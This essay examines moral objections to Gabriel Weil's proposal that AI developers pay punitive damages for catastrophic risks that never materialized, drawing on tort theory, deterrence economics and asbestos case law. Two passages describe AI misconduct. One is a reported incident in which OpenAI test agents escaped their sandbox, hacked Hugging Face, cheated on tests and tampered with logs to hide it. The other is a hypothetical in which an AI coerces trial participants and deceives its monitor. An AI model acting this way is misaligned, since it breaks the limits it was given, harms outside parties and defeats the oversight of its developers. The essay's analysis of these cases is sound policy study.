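# Moral objections to punishing AI developers for risks that never materialized

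## How a developer could be punished for a catastrophe that did not happen

Punishing an AI developer for a risk that never materialized means making it pay, or prosecuting it, for creating a chance of catastrophe, even though none occurred. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar at Touro Law in New York, has developed one detailed version of the idea. Since 2024 he has argued that American courts should add an amount for the averted disaster to the damages in ordinary lawsuits over smaller harms. Most of the objections are moral. Nobody suffered the catastrophe, so it is unclear whom the money would compensate, and many people feel that someone whose gamble turned out well deserves less punishment than someone whose gamble turned out badly.

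### Tort law and its two kinds of damages

Tort law deals with civil wrongs other than breach of contract. One party sues another, usually for money, and no prosecutor takes part. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Weil gives the examples of car accidents, punches, medical malpractice and defective products. In most such cases the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. For a few unusually dangerous activities, courts instead apply strict liability, under which the defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful it was.

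A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which are money to cover the plaintiff's own loss. In theory, the sum is large enough that the plaintiff would be just as willing to be hurt and compensated as never to be hurt. Sometimes a court adds punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others. American judges allow these only where the defendant acted with malice or with recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The jury then sets the amount, though the constitutional guarantee of due process limits how large it can be relative to the compensation.

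A plaintiff can collect only what the developer and its insurer are able to pay. Weil told Filan that, as far as he knows, the largest liability policies cover around $10 billion. Filan pointed out that American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover about 1,000 deaths. A developer whose system killed a million people would go bankrupt with most of the damages unpaid. After a worse disaster there might be no working courts, and after human extinction no one would be left to sue. An uninsurable risk is a risk of harm so large that no one could make the responsible party pay for it afterwards.

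Suppose a developer's assets and insurance total $50 billion. It would lose that amount whether it caused $50 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so compensatory liability gives it no additional reason to avoid the larger harm.

### Weil's near-miss risk charge

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a form of punitive damages for disasters so large that nobody could collect compensation afterward. These damages would "pull forward" the liability for such uninsurable disasters into cases where the harm is small enough to pay for. The award would follow a near miss, which is an incident that does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have been a catastrophe. The risk charge is the part of the award based on the catastrophe that did not occur.

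*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) works through an example in which an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug and has trouble finding volunteers honestly. Instead of reporting the problem, the system deceives and coerces people into taking part, hides this from the humans in charge, and fools a second AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug badly injures the participants, and they sue.

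Say there are 100 participants and each has suffered $100,000 of harm. Compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The rest is multiplication and division:

- expected cost of the catastrophe: 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion
- risk charge per plaintiff: $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million

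Each participant therefore receives $20.1 million, of which $100,000 is for the injury. The risk charge is 200 times the compensation. It is also proportional to the jury's estimate of the probability, so the developer would owe $200 million if the estimate were 0.02 percent and $20 billion if it were 2 percent.

Very small probabilities can dominate the sum. In the Filan interview, Weil imagined a system that might kill a million people, with a probability of one in 10,000, or wipe out humanity, with a probability of one in a million. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second, with eight billion people alive, to 8,000. At the regulators' figure of $10 million a life, the charges would be $1 billion and $80 billion. An $80 billion charge would bankrupt many firms, which is the problem the scheme was meant to avoid.

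Weil's test asks the jury to estimate what risk of a worse outcome the people who trained and deployed this particular system should have seen when they made those decisions. This is different from the odds that AI in general will destroy humanity. It is also different from the chance of a worse outcome as judged at trial, which is in one sense zero, since everyone knows by then that it did not happen. The failure is evidence of what the developers should have thought, though Weil warns against reading too much into it. In the clinical trial example, the system may have had narrow goals or planned only a short way ahead, and so was never going to do anything worse. Weil answers that the people who deployed it probably could not have been confident of this beforehand. He expects rival experts to argue over the number in front of the jury, much as they already do over other damages, and he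 thinks rough estimates will be good enough as long as juries do not consistently lean to one side.

The example puts the whole $2 billion on one lawsuit, but Weil's general scheme would spread the charge over all the payable cases a given risk might produce. The charge would be larger for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely. Weil has not settled how large a harm must be to count as uninsurable. His paper used $1 trillion, but when speaking to Filan he preferred to start with a lower figure and let a developer raise it by showing that it could buy more insurance. A developer with a $100 billion policy would then owe a risk charge only for harms above $100 billion.

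Weil acknowledges that his proposal conflicts with existing law in several ways. He would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, because plaintiffs will seldom be able to prove either when an AI system does something its makers did not want. Punitive damages would then be available for ordinary negligence and even under strict liability. Courts are also reluctant to approve punitive awards that are many times the compensation, which is a problem for a ratio of 200 to 1. He also concedes that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from unrealized risks. Where courts have used punitive damages to make up for weak deterrence, the defendant had typically already done a great deal of harm, and few of the victims were likely to sue successfully. Weil maintains that state courts have the power to make these changes, but he thinks legislation is the more likely route. A legislature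 could announce the rule before the first case arises and could send part of each award to an AI safety fund instead of to the plaintiffs.

### A candidate near miss: the Hugging Face incident

Weil had to invent an example when he published the proposal, but a possible real one occurred in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking abilities by running them as agents, AI systems that carry out a chain of actions without a person directing each step. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. Chris Painter, who heads METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents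 After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI described the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that it had yet identified from its models (*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*).

The harm seems to have been small enough to compensate. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported in late July that Hugging Face had chosen not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The $100 million is a hundredth of what Weil thinks a large liability policy can cover, though an opening demand is not a measure of loss.

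It is harder to say whether the incident could have been a catastrophe. Painter testified that the agents found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, in part by attempting to interfere with logs. He called the hack "just an offshoot" of the agents' "much more ambitious goal". According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI learned of the break-in days later, from Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators that recent incidents of this sort "are our warning shots". OpenAI, however, traces the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies, ones their developer did not want, to solve hard tasks. An agent bent on finishing a test would not necessarily go on to do wider damage. Weil's reasoning about the clinical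 trial would apply here too, because even if the agents' aims were narrow, OpenAI probably could not have been confident of that in advance. But his formula needs a probability, and a jury in this case would have little beyond expert opinion to estimate it from.

The incident also shows what dropping the malice or recklessness requirement would change. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Delangue himself saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, so under present law a claim for punitive damages would probably depend on whether OpenAI was reckless. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring a warning one has understood may be reckless, while missing it is at most careless, so the claim would depend largely on which of the two OpenAI did, a distinction that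 would not matter under Weil's rule.

No plaintiff has yet asked a court to apply this idea to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 29 September 2026 a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's computer-access statute, and alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the intrusion either knowingly or in "willful blindness". It seeks an injunction barring OpenAI from entering other people's computers without authorization and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. It does not ask for damages. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". Under a 2025 California law, the company cannot escape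 liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

Two more suits followed in November. Four nonprofit groups sued five AI developers, again for an injunction, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The Attorney General's complaint, filed on 16 November according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026), does seek money, as civil penalties for breaking existing law.

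Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, summarized his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it." This compensatory principle would cover Hugging Face's repairs, but not damage that OpenAI might have caused but didn't.

### Four forms of sanction

There are at least four ways to punish a developer for the larger danger, and a moral objection that rules out one may not apply to another.

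Weil proposes the near-miss risk charge. It can be imposed only after an accident injures someone who then sues, and its size depends on the catastrophe that a jury thinks the developer risked.

The state can charge a company, or the people who run it, with endangerment. This is the crime of creating a danger, whether or not anyone is hurt. The penalty may be a fine, or prison for an individual. Prosecutors usually have to prove that the defendant had a particular state of mind. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the same hearing, said that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal statutes that depend on human intent.

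A third possibility is a penalty for breaching a safety duty announced in advance. A legislature or regulator sets the duty, such as keeping test agents off the public internet, and then fines any developer that breaches it. The fine can follow a published scale, so no jury has to estimate how likely a disaster was. The Attorney General's claim for civil penalties is similar, although the unfair-competition statute behind it applies to businesses generally and was not written as a safety code for AI.

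The last is a fee or insurance premium paid beforehand. Alongside the risk charge, Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer nor raise enough capital of its own could not deploy. He is less keen on a tax on AI risk. A government can tax carbon because it knows roughly how much damage a ton of carbon dioxide adds, but nobody knows how much a given decision at an AI company adds to the risk. A fee or premium is hardly a punishment, since a developer can owe it without having done anything wrong. It can also influence developers who feel sure no near miss will occur. Weil admits that they have little to fear from the risk charge, which only a near miss can trigger.

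### Three theories behind the objections

The moral arguments over these sanctions draw on three theories, which disagree about what a sanction is for.

Corrective justice is the principle that someone who wrongfully injures another must repair that injury. It links one wrongdoer to one victim and bases the payment on the victim's loss, so it easily explains the trial participants' $100,000 but cannot easily explain their $20 million.

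Retributivists believe that only what a wrongdoer deserves can justify punishment, and that the punishment must be proportionate to it. They would reject a $2 billion award against a developer who had not behaved badly enough to deserve it, however much good the award might do.

Deterrence theory holds that sanctions are justified by the harmful conduct they discourage. A deterrence theorist treats the $2 billion as a price rather than as compensation or deserved punishment. The amount is right if the prospect of paying it leads developers to take as much care as the danger warrants.

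## The deterrence case for charging developers for risk

The strongest case for a risk charge starts from a developer's decision about how much to spend on safety. The prospect of paying damages normally encourages care, because a careful firm expects to pay less, but damages beyond what the firm can pay add no further incentive.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the incentive to be careful. For example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even when it should not build one. It may also spend too little on the plant's safety.

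The same problem arises with AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer worth $50 billion is about to deploy a system with a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer could halve that chance by spending $500 million.

| Illustration | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.2% | 0.1% | |
| Expected harm to society | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
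| Developer's expected loss | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The precaution's benefit to society is twice its cost, but the developer would spend ten times what it saves. A developer that cares only about money will decline. Shavell found that this problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing under a negligence rule, even if an accident happens. If courts treated skipping the precaution as negligent, taking it would save the developer its whole $100 million expected loss, but that is only a fifth of the precaution's cost. The developer would have to be worth $250 billion before the precaution paid for itself under negligence, and $500 billion under strict liability.

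The developer would not choose to insure itself either. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover, if anyone sold it, would be $2 billion, and $1.9 billion of that would go toward losses the developer would never have borne. Shavell considered several government interventions, including compulsory insurance, direct safety regulation and the threat of prison, all of which have drawbacks. Compulsory insurance can even make a firm less careful if the insurer cannot tell how careful the firm is, because its own assets are no longer at stake.

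Weil's risk charge is another remedy. If the developer expected to pay the full $2 billion, and the $500 million precaution would cut this to $1 billion, it would take the precaution. A deterrence theorist can support the charge even while denying that exposing people to risk wrongs them when no harm follows, because the catastrophe would be very bad and the prospect of paying makes it less likely.

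### Making up for the cases that escape

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that deterrence ordinarily calls for punitive damages, which go beyond the plaintiff's loss, only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability for harm it caused. The total award should then equal the harm divided by the chance that a court will hold the injurer liable. Suppose a factory's chemical leaks each do $1 million of damage, and the victims trace one leak in four. The factory should pay $4 million for each leak they trace, so that it pays an average of $1 million per leak.

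On deterrence grounds, Calandrillo (2010) concluded that courts should award punitive damages wherever injurers might escape liability, even if the defendant did nothing egregious, and should abandon the Supreme Court's guideline limiting those damages to ten times the compensation. Weil's scheme requires both changes.

But his charge differs from Polinsky and Shavell's rule. The factory's three untraced leaks happened, and people living nearby bore $3 million of uncompensated damage. The factory's payment under the rule equals the harm from all four leaks. A developer pays the risk charge before any catastrophe has happened, so it has left no such victims, and if the catastrophe does happen, nobody can collect. Its payments equal the harm only on average across all possible outcomes.

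Courts could not solve this by applying the original rule to the catastrophe itself, because they would be multiplying a debt that nobody can collect. Weil therefore moves the payment to an accident that would not bankrupt the developer. A deterrence theorist can easily accept this change, because a developer deciding whether to deploy should care as much about a dollar it might lose after a near miss as about a dollar it might lose after a catastrophe. The change is much harder to accept for anyone who thinks the factory should pay $4 million only because it did $4 million of damage.

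The charge also has to be larger if near misses are rare. Suppose only one in ten deployments with this level of risk leads to a near miss. A $2 billion charge would then cost developers an average of $200 million per deployment, a tenth of the expected harm. To restore the incentive, the one developer taken to court would have to pay $20 billion.

The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* produces this result. A plaintiff's share of the charge is

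S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

where N is the expected harm too large for anyone to pay for, CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is all the payable harm that the developer's conduct could have been expected to cause. The last fraction raises or lowers the share according to how closely preventing this kind of injury goes with preventing the catastrophe. Set it at 1, and return to the clinical trial with its $10 million of injuries. If such an accident had a one in ten chance of happening, CT is $1 million. The participants' combined charge is then $2 billion × 10, or $20 billion.

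Weil's advice on applying the formula is less clear. He suggests finding CT by estimating how much payable harm the system has actually done. That would make CT $10 million and bring the charge back to $2 billion. A jury that followed this advice instead of the definition would charge a tenth of what deterrence requires.

The charge can be scaled up only as far as the developer can pay. A developer worth $50 billion could pay $20 billion, but if fewer than one deployment in 25 led to a near miss, the necessary charge would exceed everything it owned. The scheme would also fail if developers found cheap ways to prevent small accidents that did little to prevent large ones. A developer that eliminated small accidents would never pay the charge, however dangerous its systems remained. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, though a system that could hide its faults until it was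 able to do serious damage would cause both.

### Using one developer to deter the rest

The $20 billion charge invites an objection usually associated with Immanuel Kant. Nine other developers took the same risk and pay nothing, while the tenth pays $18 billion more than the expected harm of its deployment. The only reason to charge the extra $18 billion is to influence what developers do. If it is wrong to make someone suffer merely as a means to other people's safety, the extra charge looks wrong. Critics of deterrence theory often raise a more extreme case, in which the authorities punish someone they know is innocent because the public believes that person is guilty and the punishment will discourage crime.

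The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart answered this kind of objection in 1959 by separating the question of why a society should have punishment at all from the question of whom it may punish. Commentary from Pomona College explains that Hart thought the utilitarians, who judge institutions by their good effects, were right about the first question and the retributivists about the second. Punishment is expensive and hurts people, so it needs compensating benefits, as Gardner puts it in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*. But those benefits do not entitle the state to punish just anyone. According to Pomona College's *Hart's Combined Theory*, Hart held that enforcing the law is fair only if people have an opportunity to avoid punishment, which requires limiting it to the voluntary acts of mentally competent people.

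Hart's answer deals well with the case of the framed innocent. It also gives Weil a partial defence, because the charge falls only on a developer that chose to deploy a dangerous system and could have held back. The size of the charge is harder to defend this way, since showing that the state may punish someone does not show how much it may take. A supporter could reply that all ten developers faced the same one in ten chance of paying $20 billion, so each faced an expected charge of $2 billion. Similarly, train companies catch a small share of fare dodgers and fine them many times the fare, and few people think the passengers who are caught have been used.

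The fare dodger, however, broke a rule. Weil would impose the charge even under strict liability, where a developer may have taken every reasonable precaution and could have been sure of avoiding liability only by not deploying. Such a developer had a chance to avoid paying, but it seems strange to call it an offender.

Jason Lee Byas, of the University of Michigan, raises a related difficulty for theories that let legislatures pursue good consequences while judges stick to desert. A legislature could penalize a blameless activity because doing so would be useful, and judges who punished only those who broke the law would still be punishing innocent people. A defender of Hart can answer that fairness must constrain legislators too. That seems right, but then a legislature cannot justify a punitive risk charge just by showing that it deters. It must also explain why it is fair to punish a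 developer for deploying the system.

### A price or a punishment

Deterrence theorists can avoid giving that explanation by denying that the charge is a punishment. Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, distinguished prices from sanctions in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). According to the summary hosted by the Cato Institute, a sanction is a penalty for doing what is forbidden, while a price is money the state exacts for doing what is permitted. A price depends on how much harm an act does, not on the actor's state of mind. A sanction is usually heavier if the harm was intentional or malicious, and it need not vary with the amount of harm.

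Weil's charge looks like a price by this test, because it rises with the expected harm and doesn't require malice or recklessness. If it is a price, and deploying a system is worth $3 billion to its developer but creates $2 billion of expected harm, the developer does nothing wrong by paying the charge and deploying the system.

But then legislators should not call the risk charge punishment. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, similarly objected to courts calling damages "punitive" when they cover losses that ordinary compensation leaves out. He thought the label spread confusion, and that a court trying to compensate someone fully should say so. The risk charge does not compensate anyone for the catastrophe, but honesty would likewise require legislators to describe it as a charge for taking a risk, without suggesting that the developer did wrong.

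If the charge for risk is only a price, a sufficiently rich developer could buy the right to endanger everyone. Cooter himself did not think all misbehaviour should be for sale. For losses that money cannot make good, such as the death of a child, he argued that the law should enforce the community's standard of care. If that standard requires spending $100 to reduce the chance of a child's death by one in 10,000, he would set damages at $100 ÷ 0.0001, or $1 million. This is just enough to make a self-interested person take the precaution, without anyone having to decide what the child's life was worth.

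The same method would give a smaller risk charge in the illustration. If the community expects the developer to spend $500 million to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 1,000, the relevant liability is $500 billion, half the assumed harm. The charge for a 0.2 percent risk falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, which is still just enough to make the precaution worthwhile. A jury would no longer need to value the catastrophe, but it would still have to estimate how much the precaution reduced the risk. It would also have to know that the precaution was required, and if that is known, a legislature could mandate the precaution directly.

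Cooter generally advises using prices when officials can measure the harm but do not know how much of an activity is desirable, and sanctions when they know what people should do but cannot measure the harm. Advanced AI fits neither description well. Nobody can measure a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe with much confidence, which counts against a price. Weil argues that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe either, so no rules could ensure safety short of a ban above some level of capability. For specific precautions, such as keeping test agents off the public internet, the right conduct is easier to identify than the expected harm, so an ordinary fine seems better. Errors in setting a fine also tend to matter less. Most people avoid a forbidden act whether the fine is somewhat too high or too low, whereas a mistaken price directly changes which activities are worth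 doing.

### Paying in advance

If the charge is a price for risk, the state can collect it before any near miss occurs. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory government insurance, with developers of the largest models paying a fee for each training run. The ten developers in the earlier example would each pay $2 billion, instead of one owing $20 billion because it happened to have an accident. This removes most of the objection that one firm is being used to influence the others.

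Trout makes four criticisms of Weil's plan. The first is that it would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate due process. This worry is serious, and legislation would not necessarily remove it. The second, which Weil admits, is that near misses linked to the catastrophe may be hard to find. The third is that courts' estimates would be erratic. Weil's best reply is to this criticism, since every scheme for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, and a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. The fourth is that these estimates would give developers such a noisy signal that they might prefer to invest in lawyers. This is plausible for a charge that could be $2 billion or $20 billion depending on how a jury reads one term of a formula.

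Trout would replace the jury with regular surveys of experts, including the developers. The surveys would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. In theory, experts then do best by answering honestly, provided they expect most of the others to do so. Developers have a reason to understate their own risks, so the government could leave out a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

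A larger difficulty is that the fee may not reward care. Trout criticizes the American scheme for nuclear plants, which based fees on maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run a given plant more safely. Yet Trout recommends tying the AI fee to effective compute, meaning the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A developer that spent $500 million on safety without changing its effective compute would pay the same fee unless the experts also assessed its precautions. This is the problem Shavell identified with insurers who cannot observe care, and the surveys would solve it only if they covered individual developers in some detail.

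A specialist insurer might be better placed to check what developers are doing. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours requiring a few leading developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a mutual insurer, which its customers own. Trout, who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that such an insurer could monitor its members and fund safety research. It still could not pay for a catastrophe larger than its resources.

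Trout concedes that governments, too, are judgment proof against existential risk. The government scheme would be worthless as insurance after human extinction, but it could still deter developers because they would have paid before training the system.

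## The corrective-justice objection that there is nothing to repair

A government fee would be a public levy, but courts would impose Weil's risk charge in private lawsuits. Many legal philosophers think a court in such a suit may only make the defendant repair what it did to the plaintiff. Their objection has three steps:

1. A court may order a defendant to pay a plaintiff only to repair an injury that the defendant wrongfully did to that plaintiff.
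2. A catastrophe that never happened injured nobody.
3. So the developer owes nobody anything for it.

The argument does not affect ordinary compensation. In Weil's clinical trial example, the developer still owes the 100 participants $10 million for their injuries, but not the additional $2 billion for the catastrophe it risked. The second step is hard to dispute unless being put at risk is itself an injury, so most of the disagreement is about the first step.

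### Doer and sufferer

Aristotle thought of two private parties as equals until one wrongs the other, when a judge restores the equality. *Civil Recourse, Not Corrective Justice* (Zipursky, 2003) explains that the legal theorist Ernest Weinrib adapted this idea with help from Kant. A driver who carelessly breaks a pedestrian's leg usually gains nothing that a judge could transfer to the pedestrian. For Weinrib, the judge uses compensation to correct the violation of the pedestrian's rights.

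Weinrib also held that the positions of the wrongdoer and the victim are inseparable. The driver must pay, and the pedestrian should receive the money, for the same reason, that this driver broke this pedestrian's leg. Without an injury, Weinrib wrote, "there is no sufferer to whom the actor is liable" (quoted in Adar and Perry, *Negligence Without Harm*, 2022). He acknowledged that whether a careless act hurts someone can look morally arbitrary. But the injury distinguishes one person from everyone else who was in danger, and gives that person a claim the others lack.

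Jules Coleman's version of the theory, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law*, uses the example of two reckless drivers, only one of whom hurts anybody. Both have done wrong, but only the one who caused harm is liable. In another of Coleman's cases, much closer to a near miss, a reckless person who is lucky enough to cause only minor damage owes compensation for that damage and nothing more. Arthur Ripstein starts from fair terms of interaction, which balance each person's liberty against everyone else's security. Someone who takes more liberty than these terms allow must bear the resulting losses, so if no losses result, there are none for a court to shift to that person.

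The best-known judicial statement of the idea is Benjamin Cardozo's 1928 opinion in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*. Railway guards helping a man onto a train dislodged his parcel, which contained fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales, which hit Helen Palsgraf farther along the platform. Cardozo held that negligence "in the air" was not enough. Palsgraf had to show a wrong to herself, and the guards could not have foreseen any danger to someone standing where she was.

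Palsgraf was injured but, in Cardozo's view, had not been wronged. The trial participants were both injured and wronged, and can recover $100,000 each. For the rest of Weil's charge, however, they are in a position like Palsgraf's, because they rely almost entirely on the danger to other people.

### Exposure without injury

Courts have mostly refused to compensate people who were exposed to a danger but are not yet ill, though not always for Weinrib's reasons. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, spent about an hour each working day for three years removing asbestos insulation. His employer admitted negligence. One of his experts estimated his added risk of death at 1 to 5 percent and another at 1 to 3 percent, but he had no symptoms. He sued for his fear of cancer and for the cost of extra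 medical checkups, which he put at $950 a year for 36 years.

The Court rejected both claims. It held that Buckley could not recover for distress until he developed symptoms, and it declined to create an ordinary right to a lump sum for checkups. Its reasons were largely practical. Juries would have trouble telling serious claims from trivial ones, and the number of claims might be enormous, since an estimated 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. Early payments might also leave less money for people who later became ill. The majority nevertheless accepted that Buckley had "suffered wrong at the hands of a negligent employer", which makes the case hard to cite as proof that there is no wrong without injury.

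The risk charge would not bring a flood of claims from people who were merely frightened, because only people injured by a near miss could sue for it. The worry about unpredictable liability is more serious, because one reading of Weil's formula produces a charge ten times as large as another.

American state courts have disagreed about whether plaintiffs with no present injury can recover the cost of medical checkups. Some have allowed these claims, often with restrictions such as payment through a court-supervised fund. The Illinois Supreme Court refused one in 2020, explaining that requiring a present injury gives judges and juries "a workable standard" (quoted in Schwartz and Appel 2024).

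In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied more directly on the absence of injury. The claimants had pleural plaques, patches of thickening on the membrane around the lungs that indicate exposure to asbestos but normally cause no symptoms. According to Pinsent Masons' *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)*, people with plaques do not necessarily develop other asbestos-related conditions. The claimants argued that the plaques, the risk of future illness and their anxiety together added up to an injury, even if none was an injury by itself. All five judges disagreed, and Lord Scott compared the argument to adding nought to nought. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, the court held that neither the risk nor anxiety about it counted as damage.

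Northern Ireland's legislature responded with a statute that classified the plaques as an injury but did not let people sue for risk alone. The *Damages (Asbestos-related Conditions) Act (Northern Ireland) 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011) describe the statute's background. The UK Supreme Court later took a broad view of injury in *Dryden and Others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018). Exposure to platinum salts had made workers sensitive to them, and the court decided that this sensitivity was an injury because it reduced the workers' physical capacity for work.

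The damage requirement also applies only to certain kinds of claim. Stevens (2007) quotes Lord Scott's observation in *Johnston v NEI* that an employee can sue for breach of contract without showing any damage. Similarly, a business customer might sue an AI developer over a broken safety promise before anything went wrong, but ordinary contract damages would still depend on the customer's loss.

### Is there a duty not to create risk?

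Criminal law punishes attempts, but nobody can sue for an "attempted" accident. Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, argue that there are no incomplete torts of this kind. On their account, negligence law imposes duties to take care not to injure people, rather than a duty to avoid creating risks. If they are right, Coleman's lucky driver has behaved badly but has not violated anyone's right under negligence law.

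Goldberg and Zipursky do allow some suits before an injury. They compare a claim for fear of a real danger to the tort of assault, in which a person can sue over a threatened blow that never lands. They also think courts should treat a request for medical checkups as a request for an order funding care, not as a claim for damages. By analogy, a court might order a developer to pay for monitoring a system that had escaped its control. Such an order would cover the precaution but not the expected cost of the catastrophe.

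Adar and Perry, who teach law at the University of Haifa, would abolish the harm requirement. They point out that lawyers list duty, breach, harm and causation as separate elements of negligence. The breach comes before the harm, so it must already be a wrong when the harm occurs. They argue that it makes little sense to call carelessness a breach of a duty owed to someone and then deny that person any remedy.

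This objection is less damaging to Goldberg and Zipursky than it first appears. A duty not to injure people carelessly is coherent, and someone who is careless without injuring anyone has not broken it. Adar and Perry have a better answer to Weinrib, who needs the injury to connect one defendant with one plaintiff. A duty of care already connects them. They conclude that harm should be a condition for compensation but not for bringing a suit. People can already sue over trespass, libel and battery without proving material harm. For example, a landowner can sue someone who walks across a field and leaves no mark.

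The comparison with trespass works only if exposing people to danger violates their rights as walking across their land does, and this is the main point in dispute. Even if it does, Adar and Perry defend liability only for *unreasonable* risks, while Weil's charge would also apply under strict liability. Coleman describes strict liability as a duty not to cause harm through a particular activity, such as blasting. A careful blaster who hurts nobody has met that duty, so the objection is much harder to answer in strict-liability cases.

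### Paying for the risk itself

Corrective justice might also permit payment for risk itself. Christopher Schroeder argued in 1990 that people should be liable for the risks they create. The damages would equal the increase in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This has some appeal, because a driver can control how carefully she drives but not whether a pedestrian is crossing.

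Buckley's case illustrates the sums involved. If a death counts as a $10 million loss, a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000. Paying that to 21 million workers, if all of them faced the same risk, would cost $2.1 trillion. Compensating for the 210,000 deaths expected at that level of risk, at $10 million each, would cost the same amount, so the total is less absurd than it sounds. Schroeder's rule would mainly change who received the money, without increasing the total, so long as people already paid for the risk could not sue again when they fell ill.

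American courts do something similar for patients whose doctors reduce their chances of recovery. As Adar and Perry explain, the court multiplies the lost chance by the damages for the full injury. A doctor who negligently reduced a patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points might owe a fifth of the damages for the death. This answers the complaint that courts cannot put a price on a probability. But the patient has usually died or become worse, and the uncertainty is about whether the doctor caused it. In Weil's case, everyone knows that the catastrophe did not occur.

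Schroeder's measure gives the same $2 billion as Weil's for the clinical trial, but it does not support Weil's way of distributing the money. If the risk fell equally on eight billion people, each would have a claim to 25 cents, so the measure would not entitle the participants to $20 million apiece.

Kenneth Simons, who replied to Schroeder in the same law review, later called the duty to compensate "distinctly secondary". In a 1999 article that Adar and Perry quote, he wrote that compensation is ordinarily the only feasible remedy for an isolated careless act, but that this is a contingent fact. If so, the need for an injury may reflect the limits of compensation, which another remedy might not share.

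### Making room for punitive damages

The word "only" makes the objection's first step stronger than the principle of corrective justice. The principle requires repair, but it does not rule out courts ordering payment on other grounds. Coleman likewise writes that corrective justice supports some duties of repair but very likely not all of them. The objection therefore depends on the further claim that repair is the only proper purpose of private law.

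Weinrib accepts something close to this claim and rejects punitive damages altogether, because they give a plaintiff more than she lost. Zipursky rejects the claim. Courts award many remedies that do not make the plaintiff whole, and he thinks a theory of tort law should explain them. His alternative is civil recourse, the principle that a wronged person is entitled to a way of acting against the wrongdoer through the courts. *Recognizing Wrongs*, his later book with Goldberg, develops the idea. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book argues that even compensatory awards follow a standard of what is "fair and reasonable" and do not really correct anything.

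Nezar (2011), in *Reconciling Punitive Damages with Tort Law's Normative Framework*, tries to build on corrective justice. He proposes that tort law has a "moral accounting interest" in both the loss and how the defendant caused it. Someone who recklessly breaks your leg has treated you worse than someone who breaks it through a careless slip, even if the medical bills are identical. In his view, punitive damages redress this additional moral harm.

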